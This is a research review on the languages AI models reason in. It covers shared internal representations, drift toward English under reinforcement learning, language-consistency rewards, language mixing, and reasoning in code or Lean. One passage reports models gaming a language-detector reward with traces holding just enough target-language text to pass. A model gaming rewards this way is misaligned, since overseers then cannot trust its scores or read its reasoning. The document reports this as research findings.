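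Training on many languages seems to weaken the preference for English without removing it. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the lens to 54 translation tasks. When the smaller version of Aya-23 translated English into Chinese, several languages appeared in its later-middle layers, including Japanese, which was in neither the prompt nor the output, but English was still the strongest. In Llama 3.1, English dominated until the last layers, while in a Llama 2 model retrained on Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers. These examples are less clear than Wendler and colleagues' French-to-Chinese test because English was in the prompt and Chinese was the correct output.

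The cleanest test is to train models from scratch on chosen mixtures of languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) did this with English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share from 20% to 90%. It scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two of the five scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

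In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. A shared space therefore doesn't require English or any other dominant language.

However, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training data increased. This fits Wendler and colleagues' view that the middle layers hold shared concepts, which lie closest to the language the model has seen most. But these models had fewer than 200 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a current reasoning model. Harrasse and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with a billion parameters, which is still small.

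### Programming languages in the middle layers

Models also learn from a great deal of code, and some of its vocabulary appears in their middle layers. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust. Rust uses two dots to mark a range of numbers. Before the model wrote the dots, its middle layers favored tokens such as "range", "until" and "interval". None of these is a keyword in Java or Rust, but they occur in English or in languages such as Python, Go and Ruby.

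Across all the translations, English words and programming keywords became more probable about halfway through the layers. They at first overtook the correct tokens, then declined toward the output. English words were the most common, followed by keywords from the programming language the model had to write, and then by keywords from languages such as C++ and C#.

It's hard to say how much of this is English and how much is code, since "if", "for", "while" and "return" are both English words and code keywords. C++ and C# also have some of the longest keyword lists, so more tokens would match them by chance. But Kargaran and colleagues found other evidence that programming languages share an internal space. When they compared the hidden states of equivalent pieces of code, C# resembled the other programming languages most closely overall. For most of the programming languages, they found neurons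 in Llama 3.1 that mattered mainly to that language, but they found none for C# or Java. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last few layers, where the model produces its output.

A programming language may therefore be closer to a model's internal concepts than it looks, though this doesn't show whether a model should write its reasoning as code.

### How far can the logit lens be trusted?

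The lens always expresses a hidden state as tokens from the vocabulary, even if no token expresses what the state represents. A vocabulary full of English words will therefore tend to give English results. Wendler and colleagues found a hint of this when they asked Llama-2 to repeat a word. In French, German and Russian, the English word appeared first. In Chinese, the Chinese word became probable no later than the English one. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. But the same Chinese words came after the English ones in the translation test, so the vocabulary can't explain all of the English results.

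The lens also misses any information that doesn't affect the next token. A model solving an equation might hold an intermediate result in its hidden state for later use, and the lens wouldn't show it.

Finally, a hidden state can resemble the one for "flower" without the model using that resemblance. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues tested what hidden states do by copying them from one translation prompt into another while Llama-2 ran. They found that the model encodes the output language at an earlier layer than the concept to translate. It therefore seems to handle the two separately, as a shared space would require. But a model could encode Chinese as the output language in an early layer and still represent the concept in English before producing the Chinese word.

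The best evidence from longer reasoning comes from Lasbordes and colleagues, who replaced the middle layers of a French reasoning model with those of an English one and made it more accurate. Middle layers trained on English can therefore work with French input and output. All their models came from the same base model, which makes such a swap easier. The swap also helped much less in Chinese than in French, so the middle layers may not have been equally interchangeable in every language.

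### What would a shared space mean for efficiency?

A shared space doesn't reduce the compute per token in any language, since every token passes through all the layers. If the middle layers do much the same computation in every language, switching languages is unlikely to improve it. The choice of language would then mainly affect how many tokens the model needs, how well its early layers process them and how well its last layers predict the next one.

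A high token premium means more tokens and also more work for the model's early layers, which have to join fragments into words. Harrasse and colleagues saw this in Arabic, where the tokenizer often split words into small pieces even though they had built it from equal amounts of text in each language. The first few of the model's 12 layers reassembled those pieces, which left fewer layers for processing their meaning.

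If languages share a space inside a model and the model's main difficulty is reading, translating the question into English should help. Mitra and Agrawal (2026) tested whether it does in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, using two small models and multiple-choice questions. On reading-comprehension questions in Urdu and Yoruba, English translations raised Qwen 3's accuracy from 46% to 85%, close to the 88% it reached with English text for the languages with the most training data.

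Llama 3.1 scored about 44% with or without the translations, yet it scored 82% with English text for the languages with the most training data. The test uses the same questions in every language, so two English versions should be about equally hard. Something other than the model's ability to read English probably kept the first score low, perhaps a problem with the experiment.

Mitra and Agrawal also found many questions that a model got wrong in the original language, in English and with both together. These errors could come from reasoning that the model shares across languages, in which case changing the language wouldn't help. Some of the questions may also have been too hard for models of this size.

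Even if language affects only how a model reads and writes, it can have a large effect on a long reasoning trace, because the model reads back every token it writes and may build on a misleading word. This could explain why the models Saji and colleagues tested were less accurate on science questions when they reasoned in languages other than English. A model can have the same concepts in Gujarati as in English and still be worse at expressing them in Gujarati.

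## Which language do models drift towards in training?

When training rewards only correct answers, a model that works on problems in another language often ends up reasoning in English, the most common language in its training data. Whether this happens depends on the model, the language and how hard the problems are, and some models keep reasoning in Ukrainian, Thai or Korean throughout training.

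### How one language takes over

Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so it can only strengthen a language that the model already uses in some of its attempts. Suppose a model reasons in English in 5% of its attempts at Ukrainian problems. It gets 70% of those right, compared with 54% when it reasons in Ukrainian, so English accounts for 6.4% of its correct attempts. If each round of training shifts the model to the mix of languages among its correct attempts, English reaches about half after 11 rounds and 95% after 23. The change looks sudden, even though English's advantage in accuracy stays the same throughout.

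This kind of training can't move a model towards an efficient language that it never uses. If the model never reasons in English, English's share stays at zero however large its advantage is. For the same reason, Qwen-3-8B didn't learn to reason in Japanese even when Jinnai rewarded it for doing so.

Rewarding only correct answers also gives a model no credit for saving tokens, but developers can add a penalty on length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. A correct English trace of 1,000 tokens then scores 0.9, and a correct Chinese trace of 800 tokens scores 0.92. DeepSeek's algorithm magnifies this small difference because it subtracts the average score of attempts at the same problem and divides by their standard deviation. If the model always solves the problem, half the time in each language, the average is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.01,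 so the Chinese attempts end up with +1 and the English ones with −1.

A small length penalty could push a model strongly towards a language with shorter reasoning traces on problems it already solves, but on problems it sometimes fails, the difference in reward between right and wrong answers would far outweigh the penalty. The penalty would favor a short English trace as much as a Chinese trace of the same length.

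### From Ukrainian to English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes this drift in detail and calls it cross-lingual collapse. Its researchers translated grade-school mathematics problems into five languages and trained three small models on one language at a time, rewarding only correct answers. OLMo 2 had learned almost entirely from English text, while Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 had learned from several languages. The table shows the share of words in each model's traces that were in the language of the problems, before and after training, and the model's gain in accuracy in percentage points.

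| Language of the problems | OLMo 2, words in that language | Accuracy gain | Llama 3.2, words in that language | Accuracy gain | Qwen 2.5, words in that language | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 76% → 0% | 34.3 | 96% → 94% | 7.4 | 92% → 93% | 1.3 |
| Japanese | 86% → 2% | 45.4 | 97% → 96% | 6.6 | 97% → 96% | 7.5 |
| Korean | 94% → 14% | 39.9 | 91% → 82% | 14.5 | 97% → 94% | 3.5 |
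| Thai | 82% → 1% | 27.2 | 94% → 84% | 16.3 | 87% → 8% | 31.7 |
| Ukrainian | 76% → 0% | 37.8 | 83% → 0% | 17.1 | 99% → 99% | 4.9 |

OLMo 2 switched to English in all five languages. Llama switched only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai. Llama switched between about steps 100 and 250 of training, and its accuracy jumped at the same time. On one problem, it reasoned in Ukrainian at step 100 and got the answer wrong, then reasoned in English at step 200 and got it right.

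Accuracy rose by at least 17 points wherever a model switched to English, which suggests that the switch helped. Training can also improve reasoning without a switch, since Llama gained almost as much in Thai, where it kept reasoning in Thai, as in Ukrainian, where it changed to English. The researchers conclude that models abandon a language more readily when they have seen less text in it. This fits the results for Chinese and Japanese, but it doesn't explain why Llama gave up Ukrainian and kept Thai while Qwen did the opposite. The two models may have seen different amounts of each language, or the difference may be due to chance, since a few early successes in English make a model more likely to use English again.

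Larger models behaved similarly. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 almost completely stopped using Chinese and Korean, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 kept more than 90% of its words in either language.

To find out where the accuracy came from, the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo the same problems in English and Chinese. Before its training on Chinese problems, it solved 46% of them in both languages and another 36% only in English. Afterwards, it solved 80% in both and 10% only in English. Its English accuracy rose by about 7 points and its Chinese accuracy by about 34. The model could already solve most of the problems in English, and training mainly taught it to apply its English reasoning to Chinese questions.

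Training on harder problems can make a model switch to English. After 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on grade-school problems in Korean, Qwen 2.5 still used Korean for 94% of its words. When the researchers added harder problems to the training set, that share fell to 14.5%, and the model scored 46.7% on a Korean version of MATH500, compared with 27.1% without the harder problems. When they instead trained the model to imitate Korean solutions to the same problems, it kept to Korean but scored only 30.9%. Language doesn't necessarily account for the whole difference, because imitation and reinforcement learning differ in other ways. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, the model that had switched to English scored only about two points higher than the one that hadn't.

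A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. To test the mechanism directly, the researchers limited Llama during training to the most probable tokens, which together made up 80% of the probability. It then kept 82% of its words in Ukrainian, and its accuracy reached 64.2%, compared with 70.9% without the limit. The limit presumably excluded English openings because they were too improbable, so English could not spread. Some of the lost accuracy may have another cause, because the limit also stops a model from trying unusual approaches in any language.

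Llama still switched away from Ukrainian when the researchers trained it on Ukrainian and Korean together. When they added Chinese and English, 80% of its words stayed in Ukrainian, but its accuracy dropped to 63.5%.

If models learn to convert a foreign-language question into their strongest language, training on such questions could be useful in itself. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on the same mathematics problems in different languages and tested each copy in ten languages. The copy trained on English averaged 62.7%, the one trained on Chinese 66.0% and the one trained on German 71.5%. When the copies learned by imitating worked solutions instead, the language of the training problems made almost no difference to their scores.

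Huang and colleagues suggest that one factor is the models' tendency to reason in a language other than that of the question. A model that does this during training on German questions may also be able to do it with Thai or Bengali ones, while a model trained on English questions gets no such training. But this doesn't explain why the copy trained on German also did better on English questions (91.0% compared with 85.8%).

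### What does it cost to keep a model in one language?

Developers have good reasons to prevent the drift. Someone who asks a question in Ukrainian may be unable to check reasoning in English, and developers need to be able to read a trace to check it for mistakes or deception.

In the Ukrainian experiment, the researchers supplemented the reward for a correct answer with a language consistency reward of up to 0.5, proportional to the share of Ukrainian words. Llama then wrote 82% of its words in Ukrainian, but its accuracy reached only 62.5%, compared with 70.9% without the extra reward and 53.8% before training. The extra reward roughly halved the accuracy gain from training. Giving a fixed bonus to any trace at least half in Ukrainian had similar results, as did discarding mostly English attempts and sampling new ones.

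At 62.5% accuracy, Ukrainian traces would have to use 12% fewer tokens than English ones to average the same number of tokens per correct answer. That's unlikely, because Ukrainian takes more tokens than English for the same content.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a smaller loss in performance from the language-consistency reward, but DeepSeek measured it on a model with 7 billion parameters, not on R1 itself. The reward kept the language consistency of the model's traces stable during training, while without it consistency steadily fell. Math scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. A slight loss on one of two benchmarks is weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason, though later studies cite the result to support that claim.

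R1 may have continued to mix languages because DeepSeek's language reward hardly discourages an occasional foreign word. The reward is the share of words in the chosen language, so one foreign word in a trace of 1,000 words lowers it by 0.001. If a correct answer is worth 1, using that word increases the expected total reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Switching entirely to another language is strongly discouraged, because it would forfeit the whole language reward.

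Measurements in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* fit this account. R1 mixed languages in 27% of its answers to Chinese mathematics prompts, compared with 11% for R1-Zero, which had no consistency reward. But R1 switched for much shorter stretches, and 0.38% of its tokens were in the other language, compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's. The researchers were surprised that R1-Zero mixed languages less often, and suspect that it happened because they always had the models pick the most probable token.

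Other studies disagree about whether rewarding language consistency reduces accuracy. *Think Natively* (2025) describes M-Thinker, a training method that includes a consistency reward. Without that reward, accuracy improved, but the model answered every question in English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, however, cite an experiment in which rewarding only correct answers reduced a small model's language consistency to zero, and adding a consistency reward restored it without any loss of accuracy.

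A model may also earn the reward without really reasoning in the chosen language. M-Thinker uses a language detector that is applied to the response as a whole, and separately rewards reasoning that agrees with an English trace. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that models trained this way often produced poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. One trace meant to be in Thai consisted largely of repeated Thai openings followed by fragments of formulas. A high language-consistency score is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason in that language.

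Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as how far a model's traces and answers diverge from those people would write. They prove that rewarding only the answer sets no upper limit on drift, because the reward is the same whatever the trace contains. Imitating a fixed set of examples does set a limit. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, so in theory, limiting drift may unavoidably reduce accuracy.

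Their measure of drift includes the answer as well as the trace, so the last result doesn't prove that readable reasoning lowers accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people choose the correct one 90% of the time. A model that chooses it 99% of the time has a drift of 0.14, and one that chooses it 99.99% of the time has a drift of 0.60, even if both write exactly the traces a person would. A drift cap of 0.5 would rule out the more accurate model although nothing is wrong with its English.

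Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if a model wrote human-like traces and still correctly solved problems people can't, it would be using the words with different meanings. This argument concerns reasoning that goes beyond what people write, and it gives no reason to prefer Chinese to English. They also say that a model might need very little drift to do well on some tasks, and they doubt that language mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

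### Does switching between languages help?

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found, across 15 languages, that models mix languages more on hard problems. It also found that mixing increased in models trained to imitate R1, except when the question was in English or Chinese. Models may mix more on hard problems because mixing helps with difficult reasoning, or because they are less able to keep to one language when a problem is hard.

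The researchers doubt that mixing is a fault, because limiting traces to Latin or Chinese script helped on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But the limit also removes much of the mixing, since a model that can't write Hindi can't switch between Hindi and English. The result therefore doesn't show that switching between languages is useful.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* tested the effect of switching languages more directly, using QwQ-32B-preview, the model that mixed languages in 77% of its answers to Chinese prompts. The researchers blocked English words but allowed mathematical notation, so the model had to reason entirely in Chinese. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 90.6% to 85.0%.

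The researchers point out that the block itself might have caused the loss. When the model is about to write an English word such as "undefined" and can't, it has to continue with a less likely word, which could disturb its reasoning in any language. But if that were the main cause, blocking English should lower scores on every set of problems. The model did better with English blocked on 118 problems from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam. Switching to English seems to have helped on one set of problems and hurt on the other.

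The researchers then tested single switches by generating the rest of the answer with and without a switch at each position where the model switched or was undecided between the two languages. Switching made no difference to whether the final answer was correct at 79% of the 2,144 positions in their MATH500 test set. It turned a wrong answer into a right one at 241 positions and a right answer into a wrong one at 204. Some of these effects are probably accidental, because changing any word can change the rest of a long trace. Replacing words with synonyms in the same language would have shown how often that happens.

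Even so, predicting which language switches will help might improve accuracy. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict whether a switch would help, hurt or do neither. Its inputs are the model's hidden states at five layers, the direction of the switch, and the model's uncertainty between the languages. While the model writes, the probe blocks switches it predicts will hurt and forces ones it predicts will help. In one case, it made the model write "notation" in English in the middle of a Chinese sentence, matching a word the model had just used.

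The probe raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the Gaokao problems, averaged over five random splits that each held back a fifth of the problems for testing. Each split tested about 100 MATH500 problems and 24 Gaokao problems, so the average gains amount to between one and two extra correct answers on MATH500 and less than one on the Gaokao. A gain of 3.3 points on the 2024 AIME was a single problem out of 30. Accuracy rose on all three tests, but the gains are too small to establish that a model can be steered to switch at the right moments.

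Reinforcement learning seems to increase language mixing. An ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages in 9% of its answers to Chinese prompts, far less than QwQ-32B-preview, a model from the same family. The researchers also followed a small model through its training. On problems written in English, the share of its answers that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100% in 1,800 steps. For the first 800 steps, mixed answers scored higher than single-language ones, so training made them more common. By step 1,200 they scored slightly lower, but only 14% of answers were still in one language. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, so each step's figure probably comes from just 64 answers.

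### Data, efficiency or indifference?

Training data predicts the direction of the drift in these experiments better than the other explanations people offered when o1 was seen reasoning in Chinese. OLMo 2, which was trained almost entirely on English, switched to English from all five languages, while the multilingual models kept to Chinese and Japanese. QwQ-32B-preview also switched to English on Chinese prompts far more often than to Chinese on English ones. A stronger test would be to train a model mainly on Japanese and see whether it drifts towards Japanese.

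The efficiency explanation is harder to test, because English is usually both the language a model is strongest in and the one that takes the fewest tokens. The Gaokao problems are an exception. With Chinese prompts, QwQ-32B-preview averaged 1,517 tokens and got 87.7% right, and with English prompts it averaged 2,474 tokens and got 84.3% right. Chinese prompts therefore needed 41% fewer tokens per correct answer, though on the AIME they needed more than twice as many as English prompts. If efficiency determined the language, the model would have stayed in Chinese on the Gaokao problems, but it still switched to English, and its accuracy suffered.

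Efficiency may still explain why the model switched to English for some words, such as "undefined", which takes fewer tokens than its Chinese equivalents and which the researchers also consider less ambiguous. Other switches have more to do with habit. The model used English names for theorems and English phrases such as "wait a minute", which were probably common in the worked solutions in its training data. When it got stuck, it sometimes changed language completely, but it usually still failed to solve the problem. The collapse experiments rewarded only correct answers, so they don't show which language a model would drift towards if it were also rewarded for saving tokens.

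Guzdial's view that a model doesn't distinguish between languages fits the finding that most single switches don't affect the answer. It doesn't fit the finding that switches go mostly in one direction, unless the model's training data makes English words more likely. In that case, his view is much the same as the first explanation.

GPT-5.3-Codex is the hardest case for all three, because its foreign words appear in English reasoning. At the rates given in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a trace of 20,000 tokens would contain about 110 in non-Latin scripts, compared with about three for GPT-5. These figures exclude any foreign words in the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish or German, and the card doesn't list the languages that the counted words came from.

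If training data alone determined the language, a model trained mostly on English shouldn't need foreign words. Efficiency could explain them if they take fewer tokens than the English words they replace, but the card doesn't compare token counts. Efficiency also wouldn't explain why foreign words were more common in repetitive loops, which waste tokens. The evidence fits somewhat better with the idea that training didn't favor any language, since the words often made sense in context and a reward for working code would be the same with or without them.

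The figures also don't show a steady trend. A version of GPT-5.2 used non-Latin scripts for 0.012% of its reasoning tokens, slightly less than GPT-5, and the share then jumped to 0.55% in GPT-5.3-Codex. Something specific to that model's training may have caused the jump, and part of that could be chance. Sullivan and Koller trained the same model on the same data several times, and each run developed its own language quirks.

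## Would a programming language work better?

Models are often more accurate when they write their reasoning as code and a computer runs it. This can also save many tokens, because the model doesn't have to write out the calculation. Writing reasoning as code without running it doesn't seem to improve accuracy.

### The case for code

English can be ambiguous. "Double the sum of 3 and 4 squared" could mean 38 or 98, depending on whether the squaring applies to the 4 or to the sum. In the programming language Python, `2 * (3 + 4**2)` can only mean 38. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this precision as the advantage of reasoning in a formal language. Software can also detect errors in formal reasoning that ambiguous wording often hides in English, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

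Models have also learned from a lot of code, and programming keywords appear in their middle layers. Reasoning in Python therefore shouldn't be less accurate for lack of training text, the way reasoning in Swahili or Telugu is.

Code can also be very compact. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, illustrate this with the Fibonacci sequence, which starts with 0 and 1 and continues by adding the last two numbers: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. A short loop finds the number at any position n:

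```
a, b = 0, 1
for i in range(n):
    a, b = b, a + b
print(a)
```

The program stays the same length however large n is. A model that does the calculation in prose has to write every number along the way, and the numbers get longer. It has to write more than 1,000 digits to reach position 100 and more than 100,000 to reach position 1,000.

But English can describe the method briefly too: start with 0 and 1, and keep adding the last two numbers until you reach position n. Neither the sentence nor the program contains the answer, so a model that carries out the steps itself writes the same long list of numbers either way. The saving comes from giving the program to a computer, which can't run the English sentence.

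### Is the advantage in the code or in running it?

Most studies compare prose with code that a computer runs, which changes both the language and whether the model or the computer does the calculation. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) added an intermediate method in which the model writes a Python program and then works out for itself what the program would print. They also ran the same program on a computer.

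Six models attempted 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting and finding the shortest route through a network. Each model attempted each problem three times with each method.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in prose | 17.21% |
| The model writes code and simulates it | 17.37% |
| The model writes code and a computer runs it | 48.84% |

Simulated code beat prose by an average of 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from the original problems, allowing repeats, and taking the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. The interval includes zero, so simulated code may have made no difference. Even its upper end is below one point, so any average benefit on these problems was probably tiny. Running the code added 31.47 points, with an interval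 from 29.20 to 33.71.

In 33.08% of attempts, the models wrote a correct program but made a mistake when simulating it. In only 1.61%, simulating the program led to the right answer when running it did not. The difference between these figures is the 31.47-point gain from running the programs.

On the simplest arithmetic tasks, the models did about equally well in prose and code. They got 46.2% right in prose and 47.3% by simulating code, compared with 86.2% when a computer ran the code. The experiment could have missed a real difference between prose and code if most problems were too hard for the models to solve without a computer, but these scores left plenty of room for a difference to appear.

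Every method scored 0% on ten of the tasks, some of which involved sorting. Models like these can write a sorting program, so the automatic checker may have rejected correct answers. These tasks contain only 106 of the problems, so correcting their scores probably wouldn't change the overall pattern.

The six models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are of modest strength. Tong and colleagues also tested two stronger ones on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code, which fits the main result. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but its apparent gain from simulated code is unreliable because the prose score covers 330 responses and the simulation score only 158. The researchers apparently left out responses their software couldn't read. If the missing responses counted as failures, Opus would have scored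 50% in prose and 33% with simulated code, so we can't tell from this result whether a stronger model reasons better in code.

### Does code remove irrelevant variation?

Tong and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that code should be at least as good as prose. They divide a reasoning trace into the information that determines the answer and surface details, such as wording or the names of variables. They assume that prose has all the surface variation of code plus some more, because people can phrase an explanation in many ways, and that the extra variation reveals nothing about the answer. For a simple linear predictor and a single surface detail, this gives

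expected squared error = error from the relevant information + w² × variance of the surface detail

where w is the weight the predictor gives to that detail. If w is 0.5 and the variance is 1 in code and 3 in prose, the detail adds 0.25 to the error with code and 0.75 with prose. A predictor that ignores the detail has a w of zero and does equally well with both.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the extra words carry no information. But a remark such as "this case looks suspicious" may well carry information. The argument is also consistent with code being much better than prose, so it doesn't explain why the two were so close.

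To test the idea, the researchers translated programs into prose and gave models the translations in place of their own prose reasoning. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in the main test. In further tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, however, accuracy was 5.7 to 13.3 percentage points lower with the translations, depending on how many examples the translator saw. Either the programs lacked something useful that the prose reasoning had, or the translation lost it.

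### How many tokens does code save?

In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) had three models solve each competition mathematics problem by writing a single Python program, which a computer then ran. The programs used SymPy, a software library for exact algebra. They averaged 699 tokens, compared with 2,991 for an ordinary chain of thought. Letting the models correct failed programs raised the average to 890. SymCode was also somewhat more accurate overall, so it used less than a quarter as many tokens per correct answer.

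This saving depends on running the code. SymPy did the algebra, so the models didn't have to write it out. If a model had to simulate a SymCode program, it would need tokens for the program and then more for the algebra, and could easily lose the whole saving. Tong and colleagues compared accuracy, not token counts, so their experiment doesn't show how large the loss would be.

The algebra library also seems to account for much of the gain in accuracy. On 60 AIME problems, GPT-5-nano scored 51.6% with chain of thought and 61.7% with SymCode. When its programs used ordinary numerical Python instead of SymPy and had no built-in checks, it scored 48.3%, no better than in prose, even though a computer still ran the code.

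The figure of 699 tokens also undercounts what the models wrote, because GPT-5-nano reasons before it responds and the researchers couldn't count those hidden tokens. GPT-5-nano may sometimes have solved a problem in English and then written the solution as a program. The researchers also told the models to explain their steps in comments, which are notes that the computer ignores, so some of the "code" was English.

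Running a program prevents arithmetic mistakes but can't correct a misunderstanding of the question. When GPT-5-nano explored several lines of reasoning in prose, 41% of its errors on the AIME were arithmetic. With SymCode, 56% of the errors came from misreading the problem and 31% from using the software library incorrectly.

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) argue that code also works better under a token limit. They limited four models to a percentage of the tokens each normally used in a given format. At 30%, Gemini 3 Flash scored 43% when it reasoned in code and 0% when it reasoned only in comments. Su and colleagues suggest that even an unfinished loop shows what the model was trying to do. But the code answers came from running the programs, and an unfinished program usually won't run, so the successes may have been programs short enough to finish. The limits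 also depended on each format's normal length, so code and comments didn't get the same number of tokens. Grok 4.1 scored 90% with either format at the 30% limit.

### Do some programming languages take more tokens?

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five models as coding agents on the same 100 competition problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The agents could run the tests and revise their programs. The table shows token use relative to Python, which is set to 1. The first three columns compare output tokens on the same problem, and the last divides the tokens from all runs by the number of problems solved.

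| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml | OCaml, tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 0.93 |

OCaml took 28% to 69% more tokens than Python on a typical problem. The difference in total token use was less consistent because a few very long runs used a large share of the tokens. Sonnet, for example, used slightly fewer tokens per solved problem in OCaml than in Python.

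Models probably use more tokens in OCaml largely because they are less familiar with it. The Stack v2, a public collection of code, contains around 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 gigabytes of Rust and even less OCaml. For the three open models, the finished programs were about as long in OCaml as in Java, with medians of 272 and 276 tokens, compared with 190 in Python. But the median run used 6,706 tokens in OCaml and 2,548 in Python. Much of the difference came from correcting mistakes. On one problem, Gemma went through 14 revisions without getting its OCaml program to compile, or pass the checks needed before it can run. Once Gemma found the error, the same algorithm passed every test.

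OCaml's strictness may also contribute. Its compiler rejects a program that adds a whole number to a decimal without converting one of them, while Python does the addition. The strictness that makes errors easy to detect also gives a model more ways to fail. Four of the five models used 18% to 34% more tokens in Java than in Python. Familiarity can't explain this, since The Stack v2 has about as much Java as Python. Java programs are longer, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

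When the agents had to write a program in a less familiar language, they sometimes worked in Python first. On one problem, Sonnet spent 23 turns experimenting in Python before writing an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt. GPT-5.5 used Python on 27% of the OCaml problems. Models similarly switch to English when they have to solve problems in Ukrainian or Thai.

### Pseudocode and proof languages

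Pseudocode is written like a program but doesn't have to follow a programming language's exact rules, so a model can use it without making it compile. There is little evidence on whether it helps. *Pseudo2CodeQA* (2026) calls pseudocode's role in guiding code generation "underexplored".

*CodeAgents* (Yang, He et al., 2025) used pseudocode to plan chores in a simulated home. Compared with an English method, this cut total tokens per task by 41%, from about 10,680 to 6,330. The whole saving was in the prompts, while the model's own output more than doubled, from 218 tokens to 484. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so at GPT-5.3-Codex's prices the total cost would fall by only about 20%. The success rate rose from 36% to 56%, but the English method had achieved 54% in its developers' own tests, so the version used for comparison may have been weak.

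Proof languages such as Lean are much stricter. Software checks every step, so a proof that passes is a valid proof of the formal statement. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models reasoning in prose found the right answer to more than 80% of the problems in one set, while Lean provers succeeded on them less than 10% of the time. But the provers also had to write a complete proof, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of language alone. The provers date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

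Liu and colleagues had one model find the answer in prose and another prove it in Lean. The system proved 36 theorems on PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American university competition. They also note that the AI systems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad used formal languages, while most of those evaluated on the 2025 problems reasoned in prose.

A formal proof can be valid even if the problem was translated incorrectly. Liu and colleagues found a Lean version of a 1962 Olympiad problem that required proving only that every solution lies within a certain range, while the original also required proving that every number in that range is a solution. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested models on 303 logic problems and found no systematic attempt to exploit such gaps when the same model translated the problem and wrote the proof. But it warns that checking the proof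 can't guarantee a faithful translation.

### What does code express badly?

Code works best when a definite procedure can answer the question. A program can count the words in an apology, but deciding whether the apology is sincere takes judgment. A model could write `sincere = True`, but its reasons would have to go in a comment or be left out.

Some mathematical arguments are also hard to express as calculations. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues mention proofs by contradiction and proofs by induction, which show that if a statement holds for one number, it also holds for the next. A Python program could test a million fractions without finding one whose square is 2, but that wouldn't prove none exists. Lean can express such proofs, though the model still has to find them.

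A programming language can't save many tokens if the model does most of its thinking in the comments. Models usually express doubts and changes of plan in English. In the study by Wu and colleagues, Gemma and Qwen used words such as "wait" and "actually" nearly eight times per turn. On one problem, Qwen wrote a 35-line Java solution with 3,439 lines of comments.

Models can also combine the two. Lin and Xu describe a problem about polygons with m sides of one length and n sides of another, whose corners all lie on a circle with a radius equal to the two lengths added together. The model had to count the pairs of m and n, up to 100 each, for which such a polygon exists. It used prose to turn the geometry into an equation:

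m × arcsin(x/2) + n × arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

Here x is the first length divided by the sum of the two. The model then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and found 940 with a solution. Testing them in prose would have taken a huge number of tokens, but the program depended on an equation the model had worked out in prose.

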